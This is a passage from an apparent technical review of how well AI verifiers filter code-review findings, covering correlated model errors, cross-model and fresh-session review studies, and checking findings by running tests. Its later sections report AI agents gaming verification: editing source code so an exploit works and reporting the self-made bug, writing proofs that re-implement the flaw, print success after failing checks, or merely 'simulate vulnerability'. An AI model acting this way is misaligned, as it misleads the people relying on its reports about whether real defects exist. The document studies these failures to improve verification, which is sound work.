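Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared the results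 with those of a carefully tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, at least two would have failed together on only about 126 inputs.

Some of the mistakes resemble plausible false findings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is fine in exact arithmetic but can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Each of the shared faults that the researchers first analysed appeared in programs from both universities, and the program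 by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

The result drew criticism for years, partly because the programmers were students. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the researchers answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own studies for which figures were available. A NASA-led group had also tested 20 other programs and rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently. The reply adds that two programs can fail on the same input because of faults that seem unrelated, since some inputs are difficult and different people get them wrong in different ways. Likewise, a reviewer and a verifier may both misjudge a long function with many conditions, even if they reason differently.

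Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They made 69 attempts using combinations of five agent programs, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the initial 200 tests. In the million-input test, at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, this would have been expected on about 115.

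Many agents made the same geometrical mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. The agents often calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead. If the points are almost in a line, that circle can be enormous even though a small one would contain them. Of the 48 programs, 21 failed at least once. In 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these 21 programs, both failed on exactly the same inputs, often despite being written in different languages by different agents.

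These experiments concern writing programs rather than checking findings, and they use a single task. Ron and colleagues traced some of the failures to ambiguities in that task's specification. Still, the experiments show that programmers working separately can make the same mistakes, whether they are people or models.

### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at the answers hundreds of models gave to multiple-choice questions. On the Helm leaderboard, which had 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors, even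 when they came from different companies.

Some of this agreement on wrong answers may come from the questions. Some wrong options are usually more tempting than others, so people would probably also choose the same ones more often than chance predicts. But the verifier's task is equally hard whether a mistake is tempting because of the models' training or because of the code.

Kim and colleagues also had models mark each other's answers. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. They underrated more accurate models, because they rejected correct answers to questions they had got wrong. A strong verifier may therefore approve some of a weaker reviewer's mistakes, and a weak verifier may discard true findings that only a better reviewer could make.

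The 60% figure can't be used as a false-keep rate. A finding is either true or false, so two models that both misjudge it always give the same verdict. A more useful measure for verifiers is how often both models misjudge the same finding.

### Counting effective votes

A common measure is the correlation *r* between two judges' errors. It is 0 if one judge's errors are unrelated to the other's and 1 if both judges always go wrong together. If the average correlation in a panel of *k* judges is *r*, the *effective number of votes* is

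effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The formula comes from the statistics of averages. If each judge's error has variance *v*, the average of *n* independent judges has variance *v*/*n*. For *k* judges whose errors have correlation *r*, the average has variance *v*(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. The effective number of votes is the *n* that makes these two variances equal.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of the 1,000 items, 100 people had given their opinion, and the majority's answer counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.391, which gives

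9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 ≈ 2.18

With a correlation of 0.391, no number of judges would provide more than about 2.6 effective votes (1 / 0.391). The first five already provide almost two.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. In a simulation with judges of the same accuracy but independent errors, the majority was right about 94% of the time. Differences in how hard the items were explained only about 7% of this shortfall when Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

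These were language questions, many of them ambiguous, and Kohli notes that code review may differ. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested a wider range of judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, mostly by asking them which of two answers to a prompt was better. They also included a small test on code.

| Judges and task | Average *r* | Effective votes | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges made from five small models, choosing the better answer | 0.18 | 3.8 of 10 | 60% |
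| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, choosing the better answer | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 | 93% |
| Six leading models, judging single pieces of code | 0.33 | 2.3 of 6 | 80% |
| Ten judges, comparing pieces of code | 0.04 | 7.3 of 10 | 56% |

The last row shows why low correlation is not enough. These judges had more than seven effective votes but were barely more accurate than chance. Models that guess make independent errors, so a team that chose its verifiers only for low correlation could end up with inaccurate ones.

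In the second row, the three models came from different companies, yet their errors were highly correlated. This may be partly because accurate models make few errors, and those are on the hardest items. Some of the shared errors may also be mistakes in the answer key, which would count as errors by all three models at once. A few such mistakes matter much more for a model that is wrong on 8% of the items than for one that is wrong on 37%. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of random label errors and found it small, but only for the small models.

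The code task most resembles a verifier's job, but its results are the least certain. The six leading models produced only 12 wrong majorities, too few for the researchers to continue testing ways of combining these models' votes. The correlation of 0.33 therefore suggests that models share errors about code too, but it is too uncertain to rely on in calculations.

Shared errors may be especially common among the findings a model is most confident about. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with two classifiers, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no explanation. Both kinds of judge rated texts such as essays and chatbot replies, and the researchers compared the ratings with people's. On 84 of the first classifier's most confident errors, three language models gave the same wrong rating 96% of the time,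 whereas independent errors would have matched about 50% of the time. For the second classifier, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

Some of these "errors" may reflect rating conventions that the human raters knew but the models were never given. But if the pattern holds for code, a pipeline that first discards its reviewers' less confident findings will send the verifier a list in which shared errors are unusually common.

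### What agreement between reviewers is worth

In the example with 1,050 possible false claims, the reviewer found 40 of 50 defects. Suppose a second reviewer has the same habits, and the team keeps only findings that both report. On average, the second reviewer repeats 32 of the 40 true findings, one of the 30 ordinary false findings and 18 of the 30 shared ones. Precision rises from 40% to 63%. A team that assumed the reviewers' false findings were independent would expect the second reviewer to repeat only three or four of the 60, and would predict 90% precision.

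If the verifier then checks the findings the reviewers agree on, precision rises only from 63% to 67%, because the vote has already removed nearly all the ordinary false findings that the verifier is good at removing. A vote and a verifier can therefore each look useful when tested alone but add little to each other.

Agreement is still evidence, since it raised the odds that a finding was true from 2:3 to about 5:3. Kohli's results show the same thing with real models. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, and when at least one disagreed, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Unanimous panels were still wrong about once in eleven items, far more often than the once in 5,000 expected if the judges' errors were independent.

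Voting also helped a lot in the programming experiments, although shared mistakes took away most of its theoretical benefit. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated from Knight and Leveson's data that the majority of three programs would fail, on average, 19 times less often than a single program. Based on the failure rates that Knight and Leveson published, the majority would have failed more than 600 times less often if the programs' errors had been independent.

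But the benefit is hard to predict. When Littlewood and colleagues left out the worst program, the improvement fell from 19-fold to 11-fold. In data from another experiment, it ranged from about 2-fold to 64-fold, depending on the conditions the programs ran under.

Voting among the programs written by AI agents almost eliminated the mistakes peculiar to one program, but had no effect on mistakes that the majority shared. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and the majority of three failed on 131. The worst program failed on 10,469 inputs, but no group of three failed on more than 419. About two-thirds of the groups never failed. Most of the rest seem to have contained at least two programs with the same fault, which outvoted the third.

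When ten reviewers with the same blind spots agree, their agreement is stronger evidence than one reviewer's finding but much weaker than agreement among ten independent reviewers, and the tenth reviewer adds very little to the first nine. Agarwal is more pessimistic and argues from the OpenSSL and wolfSSL cases that unanimity by itself should not raise anyone's confidence. This goes too far, because Agarwal documents three cases in which the agents unanimously agreed on something false but doesn't count the cases in which they agreed on something true.

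The value of agreement also depends on the finding. If several reviewers report that a line divides by zero when a list is empty, they are unlikely to share a misunderstanding, because the claim depends on little beyond that line. If they all rely on an unstated assumption about a library, a file format or a specification, as the ten OpenSSL reviewers did, their agreement is weak evidence that the assumption is true. The verifier should then check the assumption instead of repeating the argument built on it.

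An average correlation can hide such cases. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues reversed the correct answers for items on which a group of judges with the same bias already supported the wrong side. As they reversed more answers, the average correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent, but accuracy on decisions with strong agreement fell to 79%. A team that measures correlation should also look at the individual findings that several judges got wrong together.

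For this kind of measurement, Hossain and colleagues recommend labelling about 100 representative cases. In code review, a random sample might contain too few shared errors to show a pattern, so it would help to label a second sample of findings that several reviewers reported and the verifier kept. People would have to check whether each finding is true without seeing how many models agreed. This sample can show which false findings the models share, but not which defects they all miss. For those, the team needs bugs discovered in other ways, such as through users' complaints.

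## Whether a different model or a fresh context helps

If a verifier repeats the reviewers' errors, a team can easily try starting it in a *fresh context*, a new session with none of the earlier conversation or reasoning, or using a model from another developer. Many teams do both at once, which makes it hard to tell which one helped.

### Five things that can change

The simplest way to check the false report that a guest order crashes the receipt function is to ask the reviewer "Are you sure?" in the same conversation. In a more elaborate check, another company's best model opens the code in a new session, gets only the claim, and is told to refute it. If only the second check rejects the report, any of five differences could explain it: the session, the information shown, the instruction, the model family (models from one developer, which tend to share training data and methods) or the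 model's capability.

The effect of switching to a different model family is hard to isolate, because models from different families are rarely equally good and often run in different agent programs with their own tools and hidden instructions. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) reports a test in which OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus reviewed the same code with the same prompt, and each found defects that the other missed. But only Opus could run the code, and it used about twice as much text. Neither model reviewed the code a second time, so some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs. The paper warns against calling this a family effect. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) likewise presents its results as comparisons between "routes", because the model, its settings and the sampling all differed.

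### Song's cross-model experiment

Tae-Eun Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, ran the most detailed test of a second model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 Korean texts (ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each, such as a wrong fact, a contradiction or a missing function. Claude and three models from two other developers then searched for the 150 errors under ten conditions. Each condition covered every text three times, for 900 sessions in total.

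| Reviewer | Session | Sees the original request? | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | New | Yes | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | New | No | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | New | No | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | New | No | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Original | Yes | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | New | No | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | New | Yes | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | New | Yes | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | New | Yes | 23.8% |
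| Claude Opus 4.6, second pass | Original | Yes | 21.7% |

Song compared the other nine conditions with Claude in a new session without the request (28.6%). Only the second pass in the original session differed significantly. GPT-5.4, the strongest of the other models, scored up to 3.7 points higher, which could easily be chance, though a test with 30 texts could also have missed a moderate difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work in the original session, so using another developer's model was not enough to give an advantage.

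Pairs of reviews gave a clearer result. One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%). The difference is 14 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 22). The number of errors found varied a lot between runs, but every mixed pair Song tried found more than any pair of Claude reviews.

However, the single GPT-5.4 review in this comparison found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 texts where no session had failed. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, but the difference was not significant. The mixed pair may therefore have beaten the Claude pair mainly because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer.

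Before the analysis, Song audited the records and excluded 44 sessions. Thirty were from one run of Claude reviewing its work in the original session. In that run, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so Song couldn't confirm that they were unedited model output. The remaining 14 were failed calls to the other models, which an earlier analysis had scored as reviews without findings. The exclusions raised Claude's score in the original session from 24.5% to 27.1%. With or without the excluded sessions, only the second pass differed from the fresh session in the main test.

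Claude's other records contain no raw output either, so Song calls them unverified rather than clean. GPT-5.4 ran in a program that could read files in its working folder, and Song has no record of which folder that was. The program that matched findings with planted errors looked for Korean keywords, but in the first run, which produced the 14-point difference, 20 of the 30 fresh-session Claude reviews were in English. The program may therefore have missed some of Claude's correct findings. Song concludes that the experiment does not separate a difference in model from a difference in capability.

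The experiment measured how many errors reviewers find, not how well a verifier filters findings. A verifier that can only remove findings couldn't produce the 14-point gain. To get it, a team would have to use the second model as another reviewer and verify its findings too.

Claude and GPT-5.4 notice partly different errors, and this difference may carry over to verification. Of the errors found by either of two Claude sessions, both sessions found 52% on average, compared with 46% for Claude and GPT-5.4. A verifier from another model family may therefore notice a guard that the reviewer missed.

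A different model may also make new mistakes. By a rough keyword count, about 9% of the other models' false findings came from their own assumptions, most often that a tool or feature Claude had mentioned did not exist. A verifier with the same knowledge gap could reject a true finding or confirm a false one.

The code results alone give little reason to prefer a different model. On the ten code samples, Claude in a new session had an F1 of 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request and 29.8% without it. On the tutorials, GPT-5.4 was far ahead, with 42.1% compared with Claude's 24.5%. Song did not test these differences for significance.

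### A fresh session and repeated rounds

Song first published the Claude results in *Cross-Context Review* (2026), which originally concluded that a fresh session is better than self-review in the same conversation. That conclusion was based on the first of three runs, the only one in which the fresh session came first. Across all usable runs, the fresh session scored 28.6% and self-review 27.1%, which is not a significant difference (*p* = 0.26). Song corrected the paper, but Agarwal had already cited the original result in support of *Refute-or-Promote*.

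The corrected paper still finds that one review in a fresh session is better than a second pass in the original conversation (28.6% against 21.7%). But even this comparison changed more than the session. For the second pass, the model was also told that it might have missed something and asked to concentrate on parts it had not yet criticised, which could have encouraged weak findings in a fresh session as well.

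A fresh session is still a sensible default for a verifier. It adds little work beyond rereading the code, and it removes earlier verdicts that the verifier might defer to. But these experiments don't show how much it improves *s* or *f*.

*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) tested whether a conversation between reviewer and author helps. Claude reviewed each of the same 30 texts and wrote questions about it. A new session answered the questions as the author, and another new session reviewed the text again with the questions and answers.

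| | One round | Two rounds with questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found per text | 2.64 | 3.03 |
| False positives per text | 5.23 | 8.47 |
| Precision | 30% | 20% |
| Recall | 53% | 61% |
| F1 | 0.376 | 0.303 |

False positives rose by 62%. Recall also rose, although Song's later cross-model paper says it did not. The second round contributed about nine false positives for every new error it found. Song's explanation is that the first round had already found the easy errors, so a model asked for more began to invent them. Some reviewers also shifted their attention from the text to the conversation. In one trial case, three of the four new findings criticised the author's answers.

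This is a reason not to send reviewers back to search again whenever the verifier shortens their list. It applies less to a second verification pass, since a verifier doesn't have to come up with new defects. Letting the reviewer and verifier argue could still cause the same drift, with the verifier judging the quality of the reply rather than the code.

Song suggests using extra calls for separate reviews. Keeping only the findings that appeared in at least two of three separate reviews gave an F1 of 0.393, only slightly above the 0.376 for a single review. Song reports no test of that difference.

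All these scores depend heavily on how the program matches findings to planted errors. The single fresh review scored 0.286 in the earlier paper and 0.376 here, which Song attributes to a better matching program. That increase is larger than the gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini Flash in the cross-model experiment.

### A chain that only confirmed

Song tested a filter in only one experiment, a small pilot in *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026), which is mainly about whether models have memorised the answers to coding tests. A worker agent reviewed three of the 30 texts and reported 15 findings. A verifier then saw each finding with the reasoning behind it and confirmed or rejected it, and a director made the final decision. Claude Opus 4.6 played all three roles.

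The verifier confirmed all 15 findings, and the director accepted them all. The F1 was 0.329 before and after verification, so only about five findings can have matched one of the 15 planted errors. If the other ten were all false, the verifier's false-keep rate in this pilot was 100%.

Some of those ten may have been real defects that nobody had planted, and 15 findings from three texts are too few to give a reliable rate. If the verifier's true false-keep rate were 0.74, it would still accept ten false findings in a row about one time in twenty. But the pilot shows that a chain of roles can add two stages of approval without removing any findings.

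Song blames the verifier's access to the worker's conclusions. That is plausible, but the pilot never tested the verifier on the same claims without the reasoning, or tested another model as the verifier, so the result is equally consistent with deference, a shared blind spot and a prompt that made approval too easy.

### A second family in practice

In the last stage of *Refute-or-Promote*, a model from another family examines each surviving candidate. This stage produced about five of the removals that Agarwal reports, or roughly 3%.

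That percentage may understate how useful the stage was, because few candidates were left by then. About 36 survived the whole process, so roughly 41 must have reached this stage, which removed five, or about one in eight. Agarwal describes those five as false positives but doesn't present the evidence for each one.

The other results come from the campaign on libfuse, a library for building file systems. Codex found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that Claude agents had approved, and it found three bugs that the agents had missed. With only 19 fixes, the 95% interval for the share with errors runs from about 3% to 40%. These tasks also differ from verifying findings, since Codex was checking fixes and finding new bugs.

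Agarwal did not give the same candidates and fixes to another Claude agent under the same conditions, which is the main gap. Agarwal reports that additional Claude agents missed the problems in libfuse, which is some evidence that using another model family helped, but doesn't state how many agents tried or what their task was. In wolfSSL, by contrast, the stronger agent that corrected the byte-order mistake apparently came from the same family as the three that had made it.

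Cloudflare also uses one model to discover vulnerabilities and a different one to assess the findings. It expects a model with different training data to challenge the first model's assumptions, and has noticed that different models find different bugs in the same code. It also wants to be able to replace a model when a provider changes or withdraws it, which is a good reason for the design even if the second model is no better at verification than the first.

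Cloudflare has not published a controlled comparison. The agent that first tries to disprove each finding is part of the discovery system, so it apparently runs on the same model as the search agents. The different model receives only the findings that this agent lets through, and it has access to information about the running service that the first agent may lack.

### Independence or capability?

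One view is that a second model might help because models from different families make different mistakes, so it can catch errors that any model from the reviewer's family would miss. Another view is that the verifier's ability matters instead, so a stronger model from the same family would do just as well.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence for using an independent verifier. In the study, 37 language models checked answers to problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were more similar to their own.

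Some of this may reflect how hard the errors are to spot. A strong model mostly fails on hard problems, while weaker models from other families also fail on easy ones, where a strong verifier can spot the error. The main measure, *verifier gain*, has a similar problem. It is the precision of the accepted answers minus the share of all answers that were correct, so no verifier can gain more than ten points on a model that is already right 90% of the time.

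A verifier may also treat work from its own model family differently without judging it any more or less accurately. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten recent models review their own and one another's programs. For each model, the researchers collected 109 pairs of programs written for the same request, using hidden tests to establish that one was correct and the other wrong. The reviewers started in a fresh context, did not know which model had written the code, and could run their own tests.

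The three GPT models were more lenient towards their own programs than towards other models' programs, but they were hardly worse at telling correct programs from wrong ones, because they were close to guessing in both cases. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong programs and 37% to 52% of other models' wrong programs. They also rejected 14% to 34% of their own correct programs and 45% to 61% of other models' correct ones, so the advantage of an outside verifier in catching wrong programs was nearly cancelled out by the additional correct programs it rejected.

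Even the best model on this test, Claude Opus 5.5, accepted 77% of the wrong programs and rejected 8% of the correct ones. The mistakes were probably hard to spot, since the models had submitted every wrong program as finished work. The reviewers also had to judge a whole program rather than a specific claim about one defect.

A small mathematics experiment shows the same kind of shift in the opposite direction. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad problems, of which it got 52 right. Three models then reviewed the same answers. Treating each answer as a finding to keep or drop gives these rates:

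| Reviewer | Correct kept (of 52) | Wrong kept (of 48) | *s* | *f* | *s* − *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite itself | 34 | 7 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51 | 21 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 | 46 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

Tanveer emphasises that self-review wrongly rejected 35% of the correct answers, while gpt-oss-20b rejected only 2%. But gpt-oss-20b also approved three times as many wrong answers, and *s* − *f* is nearly the same for both. The approval rates for gpt-oss-20b are also inflated, because 16% of its reviews were unreadable and counted as approvals. Llama-3.1-8B, from a third family, could solve almost none of the problems and approved nearly everything.

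The clearest evidence for capability comes from *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 competition problems, then reviewed their own and each other's. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return either the original program or a corrected one. The table gives the share of programs that passed the hidden tests.

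| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude improved GPT-5.5's programs, but GPT-5.5 made Claude's worse, so a different model doesn't help simply because it is different. Claude writing alone also did slightly better than GPT-5.5 writing with Claude's help, and cost about half as much.

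Because each model reviewed both sets of programs, the table allows a rough estimate of the two effects. Averaged over both writers, the pass rate was about 7 points higher when Claude was the reviewer. To estimate the benefit of using a different model, one can compare the two cross-model results with the two same-model results:

(82.8 + 89.7 − 91.4 − 84.5) / 2 = −1.7 points

Each model appears once as writer and once as reviewer on both sides of this comparison, so the models' general strengths cancel out. The remaining difference is slightly negative and could easily be chance. The calculation assumes the effects add up, which is doubtful when some pass rates are above 90%. Rewriting a program is also a different task from judging a finding.

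So far, there is stronger evidence that a verifier's capability matters than that its independence does. Weak models from other families added little or nothing in the experiments by Song and Tanveer, and two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as a mixed pair. But none of these experiments isolated the false findings that a whole family of models accepts, where independence should matter most. For now, a team should choose its verifier by measuring *s* and *f* on its own reviewers' findings. If two candidates do about equally well, the one from another family is probably the better choice.

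### An experiment that would separate them

The same calculation could settle the question for verifiers. Researchers would need reviewers from two families, A and B, and people to determine which of their findings are true without seeing any verifier's verdict. Verifiers from both families would then judge every finding. If *J*(A, B) is the value of *s* − *f* when a verifier from family A checks findings from a reviewer from family B, then

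benefit of another family = [*J*(A, B) + *J*(B, A) − *J*(A, A) − *J*(B, B)] / 2

Every verifier should get the same wording of the claim, the same instructions, tools and budget, and a fresh session. Each should judge every finding twice, to show how often its verdict changes by chance. Including a stronger and a weaker verifier from each model family would show whether switching to a stronger model in the same family helps more than switching to another family. The researchers should measure the verifiers' strength separately, on findings from reviewers in a third family.

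Testing whether a fresh context helps requires two more conditions, both using the reviewer's own model. In the first, the verifier works in a new session but can read the reviewer's full conversation. In the second, it continues that conversation. Comparing the first condition with an ordinary fresh session shows the effect of seeing the conversation, and comparing the two conditions shows the effect of starting a new session.

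With 200 true and 200 false findings from each reviewer, an *s* of about 0.9 and an *f* of about 0.3, the 95% margin of error for the benefit of using another family would be about 8 percentage points or less. People would need about 130 hours to label all 800 findings at ten minutes each, the time that one round of checking took at Tencent. The researchers should also report the result separately for false findings that several reviewers from the same family made. If a stronger verifier from that family rejects these as reliably as an equally strong verifier from another family, without rejecting more true findings, a stronger model is enough. If the verifier from the other family does clearly better, changing families has a benefit beyond that of using a stronger model.

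## Checking findings by running the code

A verifier from another model family still judges a finding by reading, and it may find the same false claims plausible as the reviewers do. Running the code gives a result that doesn't depend on what models find plausible. Finding 7 in the web-shop example is that the average fails because the loop has used up the rows. But calling `export_orders` for a customer with two orders returns an average, which refutes the finding. One short test also refuted the supposed OpenSSL vulnerability that ten reviewers had confirmed.

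A model still chooses what to run and interprets the output. Suppose it tests finding 7 with a stand-in for the database, and the stand-in returns rows that code can read only once. The test fails only because the model wrote the stand-in incorrectly. How the model interprets output also matters, and Reaper became much more precise when Rong and colleagues gave the model more test output and specific questions about it.

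### From a finding to a test

Finding 1 says that the export leaves out orders from the last day. Checking it takes five steps:

1. Turn the finding into a prediction about something observable. If an export for March leaves out 31 March, an order from that day won't count towards the average.
2. Write a test that states the correct result.
3. Run the test on the untouched code.
4. Run it again on a version that corrects this defect and changes nothing else.
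5. Compare both results with the prediction.

```python
def test_last_day_is_included():
    add_order(anna, day="2026-03-10", total=1000)
    add_order(anna, day="2026-03-31", total=3000)
    average = export_orders(
        anna, "2026-03-01", "2026-03-31", folder, "march.csv")
    assert average == 2000
```

The function returns 1000 on the original code, as predicted, and the test fails. After `<` becomes `<=`, it returns 2000 and the test passes.

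Without the order from 10 March, the original query would find no rows and the function would divide by zero, which is the defect in finding 2. The test would still fail before the correction and pass after it, but the failure would show a different error from the one predicted. The error message is therefore worth reading as well as the pass or fail result.

| Original code | Corrected code | What the two runs say about the finding |
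|---|---|---|
| Test fails | Test passes | They support it, since the correction removes the predicted behaviour |
| Test passes | Test passes | Nothing: the test misses the defect, or there is no defect |
| Test fails | Test fails | Nothing yet: the test may be broken or expect the wrong result, or the correction may not work |
| Test passes | Test fails | Nothing in its favour: the test demands the faulty behaviour, or the correction broke something |

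(For a proof of concept that sets off the defect instead of stating the correct result, "triggers" takes the place of "fails".)

A new finding has no accepted repair yet, so a model usually has to write one. Cloudflare requires a proposed patch with every confirmed finding. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* uses a filter to reject false complaints. When a model calls a program faulty and suggests a repair, the filter runs the original and repaired versions on the existing tests and on newly generated ones. If both versions pass and return the same outputs, the filter treats the repair as unnecessary and overturns the complaint. The filter is only as reliable as the tests, because two programs that differ only for an empty list will look identical if no test uses one.

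A test that fails and then passes can also support a false finding. Suppose a reviewer wrongly believes that the average should leave out free orders, and writes a test that expects this and a "correction" that does it. The test fails on the original and passes on the new version, although the original was right. The two runs show that the versions behave differently, but somebody still has to decide which behaviour is correct.

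### Checks that pass with or without the bug

In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, published in July, Xu and Wu (2026) measured how much evidence agents' checks provide about a bug. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to repair 110 known bugs from 64 projects in 643 completed runs. Whenever the agent ran a check after its first edit to the program, the researchers' software saved the state of the files, separated the check from the agent's other changes, and replayed it on the buggy original, the agent's repair and a reference version with the developers' repair.

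Xu and Wu give the example of a bug in how a program formats dates for different countries. An agent edits the function and then tests that it returns text. The test passes, but it would also have passed before the edit, because the function always returned text.

Of 3,730 checks, 2,548 had passed for the agent and gave usable results on all three versions.

| Buggy original | Reference repair | Checks | Share |
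|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | 1,007 | 39.5% |
| Fails | Fails | 370 | 14.5% |
| Passes | Passes | 1,141 | 44.8% |
| Passes | Fails | 30 | 1.2% |

The checks that passed on the buggy original make up 46.0% of the total, and they could not show whether the agent had repaired the bug. In 23.8% of the runs without extra feedback, the agent submitted a patch and all its usable passing checks had also passed on the buggy original.

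These checks weren't necessarily a mistake, since it is sensible to test that a repair hasn't broken anything else. The count also leaves out everything before the agent's first edit, when an agent would normally try to reproduce the bug. A verifier's proofs may therefore do better than 46.0% suggests.

The 370 checks in the second row are more worrying for a verifier. They failed on the buggy code and passed on the agent's repair, so a verifier comparing only those two versions would count them as good evidence. But they also failed on the developers' repair. Such a check might, for example, require the exact wording of an error message that the agent invented. These checks make up 26.9% of all those that distinguished the buggy version from the agent's repair. That figure shows how often a test depends on one particular repair, not how often tests confirm false findings, because every task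 in the study had a real bug. A verifier with a new finding has no developers' repair to compare.

Xu and Wu also tried replaying each passing check on the buggy original code and telling the agent whether it passed there too. With this feedback, 13.6% of runs ended with only uninformative checks, compared with 21.4% when the agent got a general reminder to think about its evidence (a difference of 7.8 points, 95% interval 2.7 to 12.9), but the agent didn't repair more bugs. In a small test with a second model, the replay results had no detectable benefit beyond the reminder's. The replays added a median of 11 seconds per run, so a pipeline can easily run every test on the original code automatically instead of relying on the agent to do so.

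### Proofs that demonstrate something else

A proof of concept can run without errors and still provide no evidence about the program. In Agarwal's work on the wolfSSL library, one proof was supposed to detect a leak involving a *nonce*, a number that a cryptographic program should use only once. It reported a leak, but it had only detected its own calculation of the nonce. Agarwal then added a rule that a proof must measure the target's behaviour. Running the proof without the library would probably have exposed the mistake, because it would still have reported a leak.

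Cloudflare found that its agents sometimes edit the source code so that their exploit works, then report the bug they have just created. Others write a test of something obvious, such as that a function for executing commands executes commands. The company uses several countermeasures:

- Each confirmed finding needs a test that runs against the original, untouched code.
- The ordinary code that checks the cited files and paths also makes sure that the test and the patch are readable as code.
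- The agent has to state who the attacker is and which boundary the attack crosses before it can file a finding. This removes claims such as that someone with write access to a database can write to it.
- Cloudflare treats a finding without a working proof as fake.

Running the test on untouched code prevents edits to the source, but a proof can also bypass the source. In *PoC-Gym*, Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) had three models write proofs for 20 known vulnerabilities in Java projects. In 338 runs, 116 proofs appeared to work. The researchers then recorded which lines each proof had executed, and only 65 had reached the vulnerable code.

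Some of the other scripts contained their own copy of the flaw. One was meant to show that a library unpacks files outside the intended folder, but it never called the library's unpacking function and instead defined its own with that flaw. Another printed a success message even when its check had failed. A third created the expected file through a legitimate call.

When the proof had to reach a suspected line, 43 of 64 apparently working proofs (67%) reached the vulnerable code, compared with 22 of 52 (42%) without that requirement. The models given the requirement also got a description of the path to that line, which may account for some of the difference. The models are old, but recording which lines run is still an easy way to check any proof.

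Comparing the original with a corrected version catches many of the same problems. In *From Runnable to Verifiable*, Chen (2026) reran a published collection of 102 scripts, each meant to reproduce a known vulnerability. By also running scripts that had given a sign of success on a patched version, Chen reached a verdict on 30 of them, and 20 gave the same sign there. One of these, for a flaw in OpenSSL, crashed the library by passing a null pointer to one of its functions, which crashes any version. A comment in the script said "simulate vulnerability".

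Many of the scripts also reported their own success. Among the 30, 6 of the 10 whose signal disappeared after the patch did so, as did 11 of the 20 whose signal stayed. A verifier that relied on these reports would have a true-keep rate *s* of 0.60 and a false-keep rate *f* of 0.55, which is close to useless. The figure of 20 is probably somewhat too high, since some of the "patched" versions came from old package archives that never received the repair. All the scripts came from one collection.

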